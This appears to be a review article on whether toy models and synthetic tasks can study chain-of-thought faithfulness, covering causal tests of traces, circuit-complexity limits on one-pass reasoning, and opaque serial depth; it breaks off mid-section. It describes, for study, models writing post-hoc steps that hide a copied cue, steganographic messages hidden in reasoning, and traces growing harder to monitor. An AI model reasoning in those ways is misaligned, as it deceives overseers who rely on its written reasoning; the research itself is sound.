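# Toy models of chain-of-thought reasoning and whether they are adequate for studying faithfulness

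## Written reasoning, faithfulness and synthetic generators

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes between a question and its answer, usually a series of intermediate steps. Language models solve many problems this way that they get wrong when they answer immediately. The steps are readable, so developers and auditors use them as an account of how the model reached its answer. Whether they can trust that account depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the steps represent the process that produced the answer. A model may write flawless steps but reach its answer by a different process, and a reader can't detect this from the text alone.

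Nobody can check a large commercial model's written reasoning against the true process that produced its answer. Some researchers therefore turn to toy models, small networks that they usually train from scratch and use to study one mechanism in isolation. The training data comes from a synthetic generator, a program that samples problems from known rules and usually produces the intermediate steps and answers as well. A trace is any sequence of steps before an answer, whether a model or a generator produced it. A reference trace is the correct one that a generator supplies with a problem.

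### One sequence, two routes

The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in toy settings, single numbers and symbols. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. To produce text, the software picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

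Take the question "What is 7 × 8 − 6?" The model writes "7 × 8 = 56", then "56 − 6 = 50", then the answer, 50. No separate machinery handles the answer. Steps and answer form one output sequence $z$, and *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions for language models, gives its probability for a prompt $x$ as a product over tokens:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, split the same product at the point where the answer begins. With $Q$ for the question, $T$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer, it becomes

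$$p(T, A \mid Q) = p(T \mid Q)\; p(A \mid Q, T)$$

The trouble is in the last factor, where $Q$ still stands behind the bar. When the model comes to write its answer, attention reaches the "7 × 8 − 6" of the question as easily as the "56 − 6" of the trace. So there are two routes by which the question can determine the answer:

```
question ────► trace ────► answer
    │                        ▲
    └────────────────────────┘
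```

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) draws the same diagram and calls the direct arrow a shortcut. The architecture permits both arrows but doesn't fix their strength. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao and colleagues, 2024) lists four causal structures for instruction, trace and answer, and a transformer can imitate any of them. In a chain, the trace alone determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction produces both the trace and the answer, and the trace has no effect on the answer. In full connection, the instruction affects the trace, and both affect the answer. In isolation, the answer depends on neither the instruction nor the trace.

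The direct route can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, because within one run a vector feeds only the layers above it. A written token carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, where the next run can build on it. Some tasks need more sequential operations than the direct route allows, so accuracy on them without a trace has a ceiling, which is the best that any fixed-depth computation can reach. A single product and a subtraction are unlikely to exceed this limit in a large model, though they might in a very small one.

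Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, define the two pure ways of using the routes for arithmetic of this form. Let $f_1$ be the correct map from question to step and $f_2$ the correct map from step to answer. In stepwise reasoning, the model computes the answer from the written step $T$ alone, giving $f_2(T)$ for every question and every step. In skip-step reasoning, it ignores the written step and computes the answer from the question $Q$, giving $f_2(f_1(Q))$ for every question and every step. Both definitions include steps that do not belong to the question. For the question "7 × 8 − 6", the correct step "56 − 6" leads to 50 in both modes, so a reader cannot distinguish them from the text. If the step is replaced with "57 − 6", a stepwise model answers 51 and a skip-step model answers 50.

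### Validity, reliance, necessity, disclosure

A trace is valid if every step follows correctly from the problem, whatever the model computed internally. For example, "7 × 8 = 56, 56 − 6 = 50" is valid, and a program can check this without inspecting the network. Suppose the training data contained this question hundreds of times and the network retrieves 50 from memory. The trace is then still valid but unfaithful, because the multiplication and subtraction played no part in producing the answer.

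A trace can also be invalid but faithful. Suppose a model that multiplies badly writes "7 × 8 = 54, 54 − 6 = 48" and answers 48 because of the 54. The arithmetic is wrong, but the trace shows how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) would not count this trace as faithful, because it requires the steps to be procedurally sound, as well as causally relevant to the answer and complete. For studying how models go wrong, it seems better to leave soundness out, since otherwise no accurate record of a mistake could count as faithful.

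Reliance is the causal effect of the trace on the answer, and researchers measure it by changing the trace. For the problem 7 × 8 − 6, if replacing 56 with 57 in the trace moves the answer from 50 to 51, the model relies on that step. If the prompt also mentions that a professor got 52, the model might write "7 × 8 = 58, 58 − 6 = 52" and read its answer off those lines. Changing the 58 would then change the answer, so the model relies strongly on the trace. But the model got 58 by working backwards from 52, while the trace presents it as the product of 7 and 8.

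A trace is necessary if the model could not have reached the answer without it. (Jia and colleagues use "necessity" for the causal dependence of the answer on the trace, which is reliance; a model may well rely on steps it could have done without.) A network might be too shallow to multiply and subtract in one run, and might have learned in training to write two-digit intermediate results backwards. It would write "7 × 8 = 65, 65 − 6 = 50", and its layers would reverse the digits again when processing the 65. The network would always be right with this text and fail without it, but a reader who took 65 at face value would have a false picture of the process.

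In a less contrived case, almost any text would work, because extra tokens give the network more positions to compute in. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a separate concern from post-hoc reasoning, meaning steps the model produces after its conclusion is already certain. If the benefit comes from the extra positions, the model needs some text between question and answer, but it remains unclear whether the particular words describe how it reached the answer.

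Disclosure, the last of the four, means that the trace mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Hint tests measure it by planting a cue to the answer in the prompt and checking whether a model that uses the cue mentions it. Suppose the professor's figure is 50 this time, and the model copies it and writes "7 × 8 − 6 = 50, which agrees with the professor". Disclosure holds because the trace mentions the cue, but the trace misrepresents the cue's role by presenting it as a check on a calculation that never took place.

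Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint makes a trace incomplete, and that researchers have mistaken this for unfaithfulness. They hold that any linear narrative of a computation spread over a whole network must be incomplete. This defence works better for the many small influences on an answer than for a single cue that changed it, because the reader wants to know what decided the answer.

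*SIFT* (2026), a work on detecting unfaithful traces, treats a trace as either faithful or unfaithful, depending on whether the computation it describes causally produced the answer. It adds that nobody can observe this directly, so every study uses some approximation. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an approximation based on the content of the trace, in which researchers change the factors in the question that the trace presents as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the trace implies.

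Jia and colleagues set three conditions on a trace. It should be sufficient, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the trace is known ($H(A \mid T)$ is low). It should be complete, meaning that the question adds no further information about the answer ($I(Q; A \mid T) \approx 0$). And changing the trace should change the answer. The network that retrieves 50 from memory shows why they want the third condition. Its trace ends in "= 50", which fixes the answer and leaves nothing for the question to add, so the first two conditions are fully met even though the network never used the trace.

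### Whether reliance is evidence of faithfulness

Two years earlier, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) had objected to tests of this last kind in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post debated on LessWrong. The post argues that checking whether a trace reflects how a model reached its conclusion requires knowing how the model reached it, which researchers mostly don't know for large models. Experimenters instead test whether the answer is a function of the trace alone, and call the result faithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, likewise describe the dependence measure of Lanham and colleagues as a proxy.

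According to nostalgebraist, a trace can be faithful without this dependence. On an easy question, the network may finish its reasoning before it writes anything, and that internal reasoning then produces both the written steps and the answer. If the network did multiply and then subtract inside its layers, "7 × 8 = 56, 56 − 6 = 50" is an accurate transcript, even though changing the 56 in the trace leaves the answer at 50.

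Even when the answer depends on the trace, the trace may not be faithful. It might openly give one reason for an answer while its wording encodes a hidden message, which the model uses later, that supports the same answer for a different reason. This is called steganography, and it makes the answer depend on the trace for reasons that no reader can see.

It may not even be desirable for a model's answer to follow its written reasoning. In one thought experiment, someone asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris. A machine takes over your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and gives back control just before you name the language. You can then say "French", which is true but contradicts what you just said, or "Italian", which is consistent but false. An experimenter who inserts errors into a trace puts a model in this position and scores "French" as unfaithful.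 The model also would not have written the inserted text itself, so it is unclear what its reaction shows about the traces it writes on its own.

The best reply concedes the easy questions and relies on harder ones. A commenter on *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, another LessWrong post, observes that the demonstrations of unfaithfulness come from cases where the hidden reasoning is slight enough to fit in one run of the network, and is more hopeful about problems with too many dependent steps for that. The reply relies on a premise from nostalgebraist's post, that when sequential reasoning exceeds what a single run can do, whatever one step passes to the next must go through the written tokens. On a task that needs the trace, the model has no finished reasoning that the trace and answer could report separately, and no independently known answer, such as "French", to fall back on. If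 the model ignored the trace and still answered correctly, that would show the task was easier than the experimenter thought.

If a model needs its trace to solve a task, the trace can be faithful only if the model relies on it. Reliance still isn't enough, because a model can also rely on a trace written in a hidden code or with its numbers backwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform, but also a proposal by Levy and colleagues to regard the trace as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to anyone. A model could need such a state even if people can't read it. Applying the argument from necessity also requires knowing which tasks need a trace for a given model, which is very hard to establish with questions collected from exams or the web.

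### What a generator can supply

When a program generates the questions, researchers can set the difficulty. They use such programs in three ways, and each lets them know different things.

A generator can supply problems with reference traces for training a network, as Wang and colleagues do. Each of their questions has exactly one correct step and one correct answer, so experimenters can check validity by comparing the network's output with the reference. They can't tell from this comparison what caused the network's answer, because a stepwise model, a skip-step model and a blend of the two all fit clean data perfectly. They have to find out afterwards which one training produced.

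A generator can also supply altered traces for testing or training, and because it contains the rules, it can compute what the answer should be after the alteration. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, use a symbolic executor, a program that replays a chain of operations from a changed intermediate value and returns the exact new answer. This lets them score a model's response to the change on every problem, including those the model got wrong before the change.

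Or there may be no neural network at all. The program emits whole records of question, trace and answer from a causal process that its author wrote down. It might calculate honestly in 70 records out of 100, and in the other 30 copy a cue and then compose steps that lead to it. Each record carries a true label, and one can run a measure of faithfulness over the set and see whether it finds the 30. (For any measure that changes the trace and waits for a new answer, fixed records will not do. The program has to respond to the change as well.)

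The closest example is again from Pan and Pan, whose causal model has separate variables for task difficulty, shortcut availability, reliance on the trace, trace correctness, answer correctness, the intervention and the response to it. To check their implementation, they set the frequency of the shortcut directly. Records generated by such a program can expose a bad measure, but they are not evidence that any network behaves like the program.

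### Altering a trace

A few interventions recur in the experimental literature. Erasing replaces the trace with text that does not depend on its content. *CASE* (2026), a method for training models towards more faithful traces, replaces every token with a filler string of dots. If the filler is as long as the original, the network keeps its extra positions and loses only the words, which helps to separate the two worries Lanham and colleagues list. Truncating cuts the trace off early, say after "7 × 8 = 56", and forces the model to answer. Shuffling keeps every step but changes their order.

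Replacing one step is the sharpest of these tests, because a model that reasons stepwise should give a different answer from one that skips steps. It is also easy to get wrong. If the experimenter changes "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 57" but leaves "56 − 6 = 50" below it, the model can read 50 off the next line, so an unchanged answer is little evidence of skip-step reasoning. *CASE* also includes the reverse test, which keeps the trace and changes the question. If the answer changes, some information from the question is reaching it without passing through the trace.

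All of these altered traces may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the text in the training problems. (The term also covers problems that need more steps than any in training.) A model may fail on a row of dots only because its training included none, and the drop in accuracy then overstates how much the model relies on the missing words. With a generator, the experimenter can add altered traces to the training set so that they are no longer out of distribution at test time. But training on them may teach the model to ignore the trace.

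### The question of adequacy

Most of this is hard to do with traces in ordinary language. They skip steps, rely on facts that the reader supplies and allow many correct wordings, so there is no single reference trace to compare them with. After an edit, there is often no single right answer either, as Pan and Pan acknowledge. Human labels are also scarce. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) counts 340 unfaithful traces in the entire annotated benchmark it draws on. To get more, it has the same model either solve a mathematics problem or justify a correct answer supplied in the prompt, and labels the resulting traces genuine and post-hoc respectively. These labels record which instruction the model received. A model told to justify the answer 50 can still multiply 7 by 8 along the way, so we can only guess what caused its answer.

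Synthetic arithmetic avoids these difficulties by removing natural language, which is also why toy models may be inadequate for studying faithfulness. A toy result is useful only if it meets two conditions. First, the experimenter must know the cause of the answer or be able to find it, and must know whether the task needed the trace. Otherwise the experimenter measures validity or reliance and reports it as faithfulness. Second, whatever produced the result must also be present in models that learned from human text, were then trained with rewards on their own traces, and may write thousands of tokens and go back to correct them. Toy models may well be adequate for studying some properties and not others. For example, synthetic records good enough to test a measure of reliance might be useless for estimating how often a deployed model fails to mention a cue.

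## Theory of tasks that need written steps

Theorists have compared transformers with circuits to study the limit on what a transformer can do without writing out steps. For a few tasks, they can work out how accurate a model could be if it answered immediately, regardless of its weights or how long it was trained.

### One pass as a shallow circuit

A forward pass is one run of the network. A longer question adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but no layers. The model runs another pass for each token it writes, so it runs about $T$ passes in sequence to write a trace of $T$ tokens.

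In complexity theory, a circuit is a set of simple gates wired together without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't grow with the input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each gate can read any number of inputs. Majority gates make counting possible, so TC0 includes adding a list of numbers, multiplying two numbers and sorting. With enough processors working in parallel, the time needed to solve a TC0 problem doesn't grow with the input length.

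Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass of a transformer can't solve problems outside TC0 if the number of layers is fixed and numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They attribute this limit to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at massive scale, and expect equally parallel architectures to have similar limits. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues found a tighter limit for transformers that store every number in a constant number of bits and round after each operation. These stay within AC0, a smaller class without majority gates, so they can't determine whether a long input contains an odd or even number of 1s.

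A trace lifts these limits, since Li and colleagues show that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ steps. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, the network uses attention to fetch the next gate's two inputs, then computes the gate in its upper layers. Later steps can read a written value without recomputing it, so the network can use its full depth again for each gate.

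*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the problems a transformer can solve depend heavily on how fast the length of its trace grows with the input length $n$. With on the order of $\log n$ steps, the model can solve only problems that a computer could solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. With a number of steps proportional to $n$, it can simulate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The constructions use idealised attention and a slight generalisation of the usual layer normalisation.

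Li and colleagues explain why a very short trace adds so little. A trace of $\log_2 n$ binary tokens can take only $n$ values, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written.

All of these results concern what some setting of the weights could compute. Training may fail to find that setting.

### Multiplying permutations by hand

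Take five cards in a row, A B C D E, and two moves. The "front" move shifts the first two cards one place to the right and puts the third card first. The "back" move does the same to the last three cards, so the third and fourth cards shift right and the fifth becomes the third. Someone gets the list front, back, front, back and has to name the final order of the cards. The obvious method is to write down the order after every move:

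| Move | Written step |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| front | C A B D E |
| back | C A E B D |
| front | E C A B D |
| back | E C D A B |

Each move is a permutation, a rule for rearranging the row. Multiplying permutations means carrying them out one after another, and each written line gives the product so far. Working out a line requires only the line above it and the next move. Finding the product of a list of moves is the word problem of a group, a set of reversible operations that contains every combination of its members.

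By contrast, the sum of 3, 5, 3, 5 is 16 in any order, so counting the 3s and 5s is enough to find it. One layer of counting gates can do that for a list of any length. Counting does not work for the cards. The list front, front, back, back contains the same moves the same number of times as the earlier list of moves, but it leaves the cards in the order B C D E A.

The moves in the card problem must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. One could therefore multiply neighbouring moves in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Sixteen moves take four such rounds and a million take twenty, so the number of rounds grows with the list, but slowly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers whose number of layers grows with $\log n$ can solve all problems of this kind. A network with a fixed number of layers eventually has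 too few as the list grows, but either a trace or more layers can provide the extra depth.

### Why the hard case is A5

Non-commutative groups, those in which order matters, are not all hard. If a group is solvable, meaning it can be broken into commutative layers, a fixed number of counting rounds finds the product. In some hard groups, a shallow circuit can still find part of the answer. One example is S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Some of these permutations take an odd number of swaps and others an even number, and a shallow circuit can find out which kind the product is by counting the odd permutations in the list. That rules out half of the candidates, so a guess is right one time in 60 instead of one in 120.

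The group A5 consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects (the two card moves above generate all of them). It is neither solvable nor leaky. Mathematicians call it simple, meaning that it can't be collapsed onto a smaller group whose product would narrow down the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses A5 as its main test, and compares it with S5 and with two solvable groups that, like A5, have 60 elements: Z60, which is addition modulo 60, and A4×Z5, in which order matters.

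| Group | Accuracy of a random guess | Ceiling on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| A4×Z5 | 1/60 | 1 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The lower two ceilings rest on an unproved assumption. Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of A5 is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. If a shallow circuit could multiply elements of A5, then shallow circuits could solve everything in NC1. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that they can't, but nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Li and colleagues and Merrill and Sabharwal attach the same condition to their claims that such problems need written steps. (The result about odd and even numbers of 1s has no such condition, but it holds only for networks of constant precision.)

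He and colleagues say the conjecture is their only unproved assumption. In the appendix they use a slightly stronger version, in which every shallow circuit fails at all sufficiently large lengths, not just infinitely many. They say this is for convenience and that the usual version would give the same bounds at infinitely many lengths. They also conjecture that a trace for A5 must grow at least about as fast as $n/\log n$, but they don't rely on this.

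The conjecture only guarantees that a shallow circuit errs on some list, whereas the ceiling is an average over random lists. He and colleagues get from one to the other by randomizing the list. Suppose a circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. Given a particular list $g_1, \dots, g_n$, draw random elements $h_0, \dots, h_n$ and replace each $g_i$ by $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$. The inserted elements cancel between neighbours, so the new list looks completely random but has the product $h_0^{-1}(g_1 \cdots g_n)h_n$, which reveals the original product because $h_0$ and $h_n$ are known. Combining estimates from many fresh draws turns the slight advantage into near certainty. The circuit could then solve every list, which the conjecture rules out. Combining the estimates works because A5 is a simple group. For S5, the estimates can be informative only about the sign of the product.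 Miles and Viola had reached essentially the same bound for A5 in 2013.

### The ceiling and three theorems

He and colleagues define the ceiling formally, for circuits of limited depth and size:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,s)} \Pr_{x,\,r}\left[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a random question of length $n$, $y(x)$ is its correct answer, $r$ is a string of random bits, and $\mathcal{C}_n(d,s)$ is the set of circuits with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. One has to fix $d$ and $s$ before letting $n$ grow, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store all the answers.

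The ceiling depends on how a generator samples its questions. If almost all lists from A5 contain at most three non-identity moves, a shallow circuit can find and multiply them, and the ceiling is close to 1. If the moves are drawn uniformly at random from the same group, the ceiling is 1/60. A researcher who wants a task that requires a written trace therefore has to choose the distribution of questions as carefully as the rules.

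All three theorems use the observation that stacking a constant number of shallow circuits produces another shallow circuit. Any procedure that runs the transformer a constant number of times therefore has the same limits as a shallow circuit.

The first theorem, Necessity, is that erasing the trace brings accuracy down to the ceiling or below. The original trace may have taken thousands of passes to write, but those passes have no effect on the answer once an experimenter replaces the trace with text that does not depend on it. The only computation left is one shallow step that produces the replacement and one pass that produces the answer.

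The Depth theorem concerns attempts to write the trace quickly. Suppose a shallow procedure produces imitation traces, and let $\eta$ be the average distance between their distribution and that of the model's own traces (0 if the two are identical, 1 if they never overlap). Then

$$\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta$$

The proof replaces the real traces with the imitations, which changes accuracy by at most $\eta$. When a shallow procedure writes the imitations from the question alone, this replacement is a form of erasing, so the resulting accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. If a model's accuracy is far above the ceiling, its steps must therefore build on one another, over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

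Locality is about the last pass, in which the model reads the question and the finished trace and writes the answer. This pass is a shallow circuit, so the model can't be more accurate than the best shallow circuit given the same two texts. The trace must therefore already contain all of the long sequential work.

If the conjecture holds, a model can't work out the answer to a long A5 problem before it starts writing, so its reasoning on these problems can't be post-hoc. Filler tokens can't help either, because extra positions make the circuit wider but not deeper. Pfau and colleagues found gains from filler-token training on tasks that a shallow circuit can solve.

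### Small transformers on four groups

He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers from scratch on word problems with 8 to 256 elements, one token per element, and tested each on 10,000 new lists. Some of them learned to write the running product after every element. On A5, these models reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. Replacing the running products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from random guessing.

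Other models had to answer in one pass. During training they received the correct running product as a target at every position of the question, so they had as much information about the intermediate results as the first group. Li and colleagues had introduced this control in earlier experiments to rule out the possibility that a trace helps only by providing more training signal. Accuracy on A5 collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while eight layers still gave 0.886 at 64. He and colleagues also found that the networks could follow the product for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, almost regardless of the list's total length.

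They then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own traces and receives a reward if the final answer is correct. This had no effect on models that already solved every problem, because every attempt earned the same reward. They therefore stopped the supervised training early, on lists of 32 elements, and continued with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (GRPO, RLOO and PPO). The resulting models scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their traces and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

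These results agree well with the theory, but one further experiment agrees less well than He and colleagues suggest. They trained four-layer models to write only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on. These models all did no better than guessing, and only a full trace worked. He and colleagues conclude that a trace helps only if its length grows with the input. But a trace that records every second product also grows with the input, and it leaves only two new elements to multiply per pass, while a four-layer network can follow about 30. The theorems do not rule out this shorter trace, and the architecture very probably allows a solution that training failed to find.

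Training also failed to find other solutions. On A4×Z5 with 128 elements, the models that answered in one pass scored 1/4, although the ceiling is 1. They had learned the part of the product that counting can determine, with an accuracy of at least 0.999 in reruns, and guessed among the four remaining candidates. Models trained only on the final answer stayed at chance on all four groups, even for a sum of eight numbers modulo 60. When a transformer fails without writing a trace, the cause may be its depth or only its training, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

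### Erasing a trace that the task does not need

On Z60, a four-layer transformer can add 128 numbers in one pass, and the models that answered immediately did so. But when He and colleagues erased the traces of models that had learned to write running sums, accuracy fell to 1/60, exactly as on A5. These models failed, even though the task doesn't require a trace, because they had been trained to read the answer from the trace in their last pass rather than compute it from the question.

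The same happened when the task was to decide whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Models trained with traces solved it at every length, but erasing the traces reduced their accuracy to about 0.5. Of the 18 models trained to answer in one pass, 15 reached an accuracy of at least 0.997.

The Necessity theorem implies that erasing the trace must lower accuracy if the ceiling is low, but accuracy can also drop when the ceiling is 1. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to know the ceiling independently, or train a comparable model to answer without a trace and measure its accuracy. High accuracy after erasing is easier to interpret, since it proves that one pass was enough.

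Tests that rearrange the trace have a similar weakness. He and colleagues construct two transformers that write identical traces for A5, each ending in many copies of the answer. One answers with the most frequent token, and shuffling the tokens leaves its accuracy at 1. The other first checks whether the trace has its usual form and gives a fixed answer if it doesn't. Shuffling reduces its accuracy to chance, although the shuffled trace still contains the answer. In both models the trace contains the same information and resulted from the same computation. They built this pair by hand, and two networks they trained to copy the same teacher reacted alike, so such extreme cases may be rare in practice.

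### Reasoning models on A5 and on mathematics

He and colleagues also gave the A5 problem to Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models, in versions with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They described the problem in words, as an object that turns through a list of rotations, and included a table in the prompt showing where each rotation leads. The largest model correctly answered 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. When they replaced the models' traces with filler, or allowed no trace, no model exceeded 3% at any length.

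The controls again make this hard to attribute to A5. On Z60 the largest model scored 0.60 on four rotations with its trace and 0.01 with filler, and on A4×Z5 it scored 0.65 and 0.03. He and colleagues report that they had wrongly expected almost no drop on these solvable groups. The models worked through all three groups one rotation at a time and did not use the shortcut available for the solvable ones.

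Even on A5, limited depth can't explain the result for lists of four elements, because a two-layer toy network can follow eight in a single pass and Qwen3 has many more layers. More likely, Qwen3 had never learned to combine such tables without writing out the steps. He et al. also report that when the trace is limited to 2,048 tokens, the largest model's accuracy on A5 falls as lists get longer, which they connect with the Depth theorem. But accuracy also falls on Z60, from 0.60 at four rotations to 0.01 at sixteen, and the theorem makes no prediction for that task.

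Nobody knows how much school mathematics a model can do without written steps. He et al. tested three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also tested Qwen3-32B on two years of the AIME, a harder American contest. They let each model finish its trace, then altered the trace and forced an immediate answer. Replacing the trace with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and by 82 and 69 points on the two AIME exams. With filler, the models still solved 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems.

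He and colleagues treat the surviving part as what a model can solve in one pass, and the lost part as what needs the trace. The first interpretation is sound, though the models might have done better with some practice answering after filler. The second relies on the inference that failed on Z60. A model whose last pass only looks up a stated answer would lose just as much on an easy problem as on a hard one.

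Two of their other measurements suggest that the last pass works this way. When they kept only the first 25, 50 or 75% of Qwen3-32B's traces on one AIME exam, accuracy was 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0%, and the kept part contained the answer for 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of the problems. When they shuffled the sentences of the traces, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points, presumably because one intact sentence still stated the result. Shuffling the individual tokens made accuracy as low as with an empty trace, even though at least a third of the shuffled traces still contained the answer.

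Reinforcement learning made little difference to this pattern. He and colleagues evaluated 22 further versions of Qwen3 trained in this way on mathematics problems, some with a reward for correct answers and some with a random reward. In 19 of them, erasing hurt performance and shuffling sentences was mostly harmless. The other three gave the same forced answer whatever the trace contained, and He and colleagues excluded them from the comparison.

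If the answer depends on the sentence that states it, the large drop after erasure shows that the model relies on that sentence. A model that worked backwards from a cue, such as the professor's figure, would show the same pattern.

### Readability and finite length

The theorems do not require a trace to be readable or faithful, as He and colleagues say. They also hold for a network that writes its running products in a code of its own, or for a model that passes itself long vectors of numbers instead of words. For A5, the argument does show that the sequential work went through the trace in some form. An experimenter with a reference trace can then find out whether the network used the symbols with their ordinary meaning.

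The theorems are also asymptotic. They imply that any given network will fail once the input is long enough, but they don't give the length at which failure begins. The eight-layer networks of He and colleagues still follow most of a list of 64, and by the pairing argument each doubling of the list requires only a constant number of additional layers. One therefore has to measure whether a particular model needs a trace for a particular question. This is feasible for toy networks, since one can train a version without a trace and check whether its performance collapses.

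### Opaque serial depth

Researchers can at least estimate how much sequential work a large model can do between two written tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They represent the model's computation across all its passes as one large circuit and mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens of the trace. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids those points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

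Depth is the number of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that must run in sequence. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ operations in sequence, because one can add them in pairs. In a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first hidden layer takes 2 operations (multiply, apply the activation function), the second takes 4 (multiply, two rounds of adding, activation) and the output takes 3, for a total depth of 9.

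Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give upper bounds on its depth. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Input length contributes little to these bounds. For the largest model, the bound is $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ for $T$ tokens, so doubling the input adds only 20.

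Changes in architecture affect opaque serial depth much more. If a model feeds itself vectors that people can't read instead of tokens, its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass times the number of such steps. If a model has an unreadable memory that persists between conversations, its opaque serial depth has no bound in terms of layers and tokens.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define a variant that they can calculate before training begins. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and an input of $S$ tokens, it comes to roughly

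$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

For the four-layer networks that He and colleagues trained, with vectors of 512 numbers and lists of 128 elements, this gives a depth of $4 \times (36 + 7 + 17) = 240$. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, about 70 times as much. The toy networks could follow about 30 elements of A5, while Qwen3-32B, a far deeper network, couldn't follow four without writing. Depth only sets an upper limit on what a model can do without writing, and its actual ability may be far smaller.

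The measure also assumes that the marked points are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a key limitation because readability has no precise definition. They add that a readable token is a snapshot of the computation, not an explanation of it. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model originally learned them from human text and still uses them as text. They designed their figure to stay the same even if later training makes the traces garbled, so that developers could determine it in advance. They recommend tracking it alongside direct tests of whether people can monitor the traces.

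A model's reasoning traces can become harder to monitor without a large increase in the depth of its computation. Sheffield and colleagues report that the traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, while OpenAI's chief scientist puts the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra may still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may have contributed to the change, but they consider the cause unclear.

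## Theory of why models learn to write intermediate steps

Training won't necessarily teach a model to write a trace, even if the model needs one to solve the task. When He and colleagues trained models on final answers alone, the models never did better than guessing. Other researchers have studied which training data and rewards lead a model to write steps, using tasks simple enough to allow proofs.

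### Facts that rarely appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that written steps help because training data is local, meaning that things that strongly influence each other tend to appear together. They give the example question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France usually doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model trained on such pages can learn both facts, and writing "Paris" first lets it use one after the other.

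The training data generator is a Bayesian network, a set of random variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables that point to it. For each training sample, the generator draws a value for every variable but includes only a few neighbouring ones.

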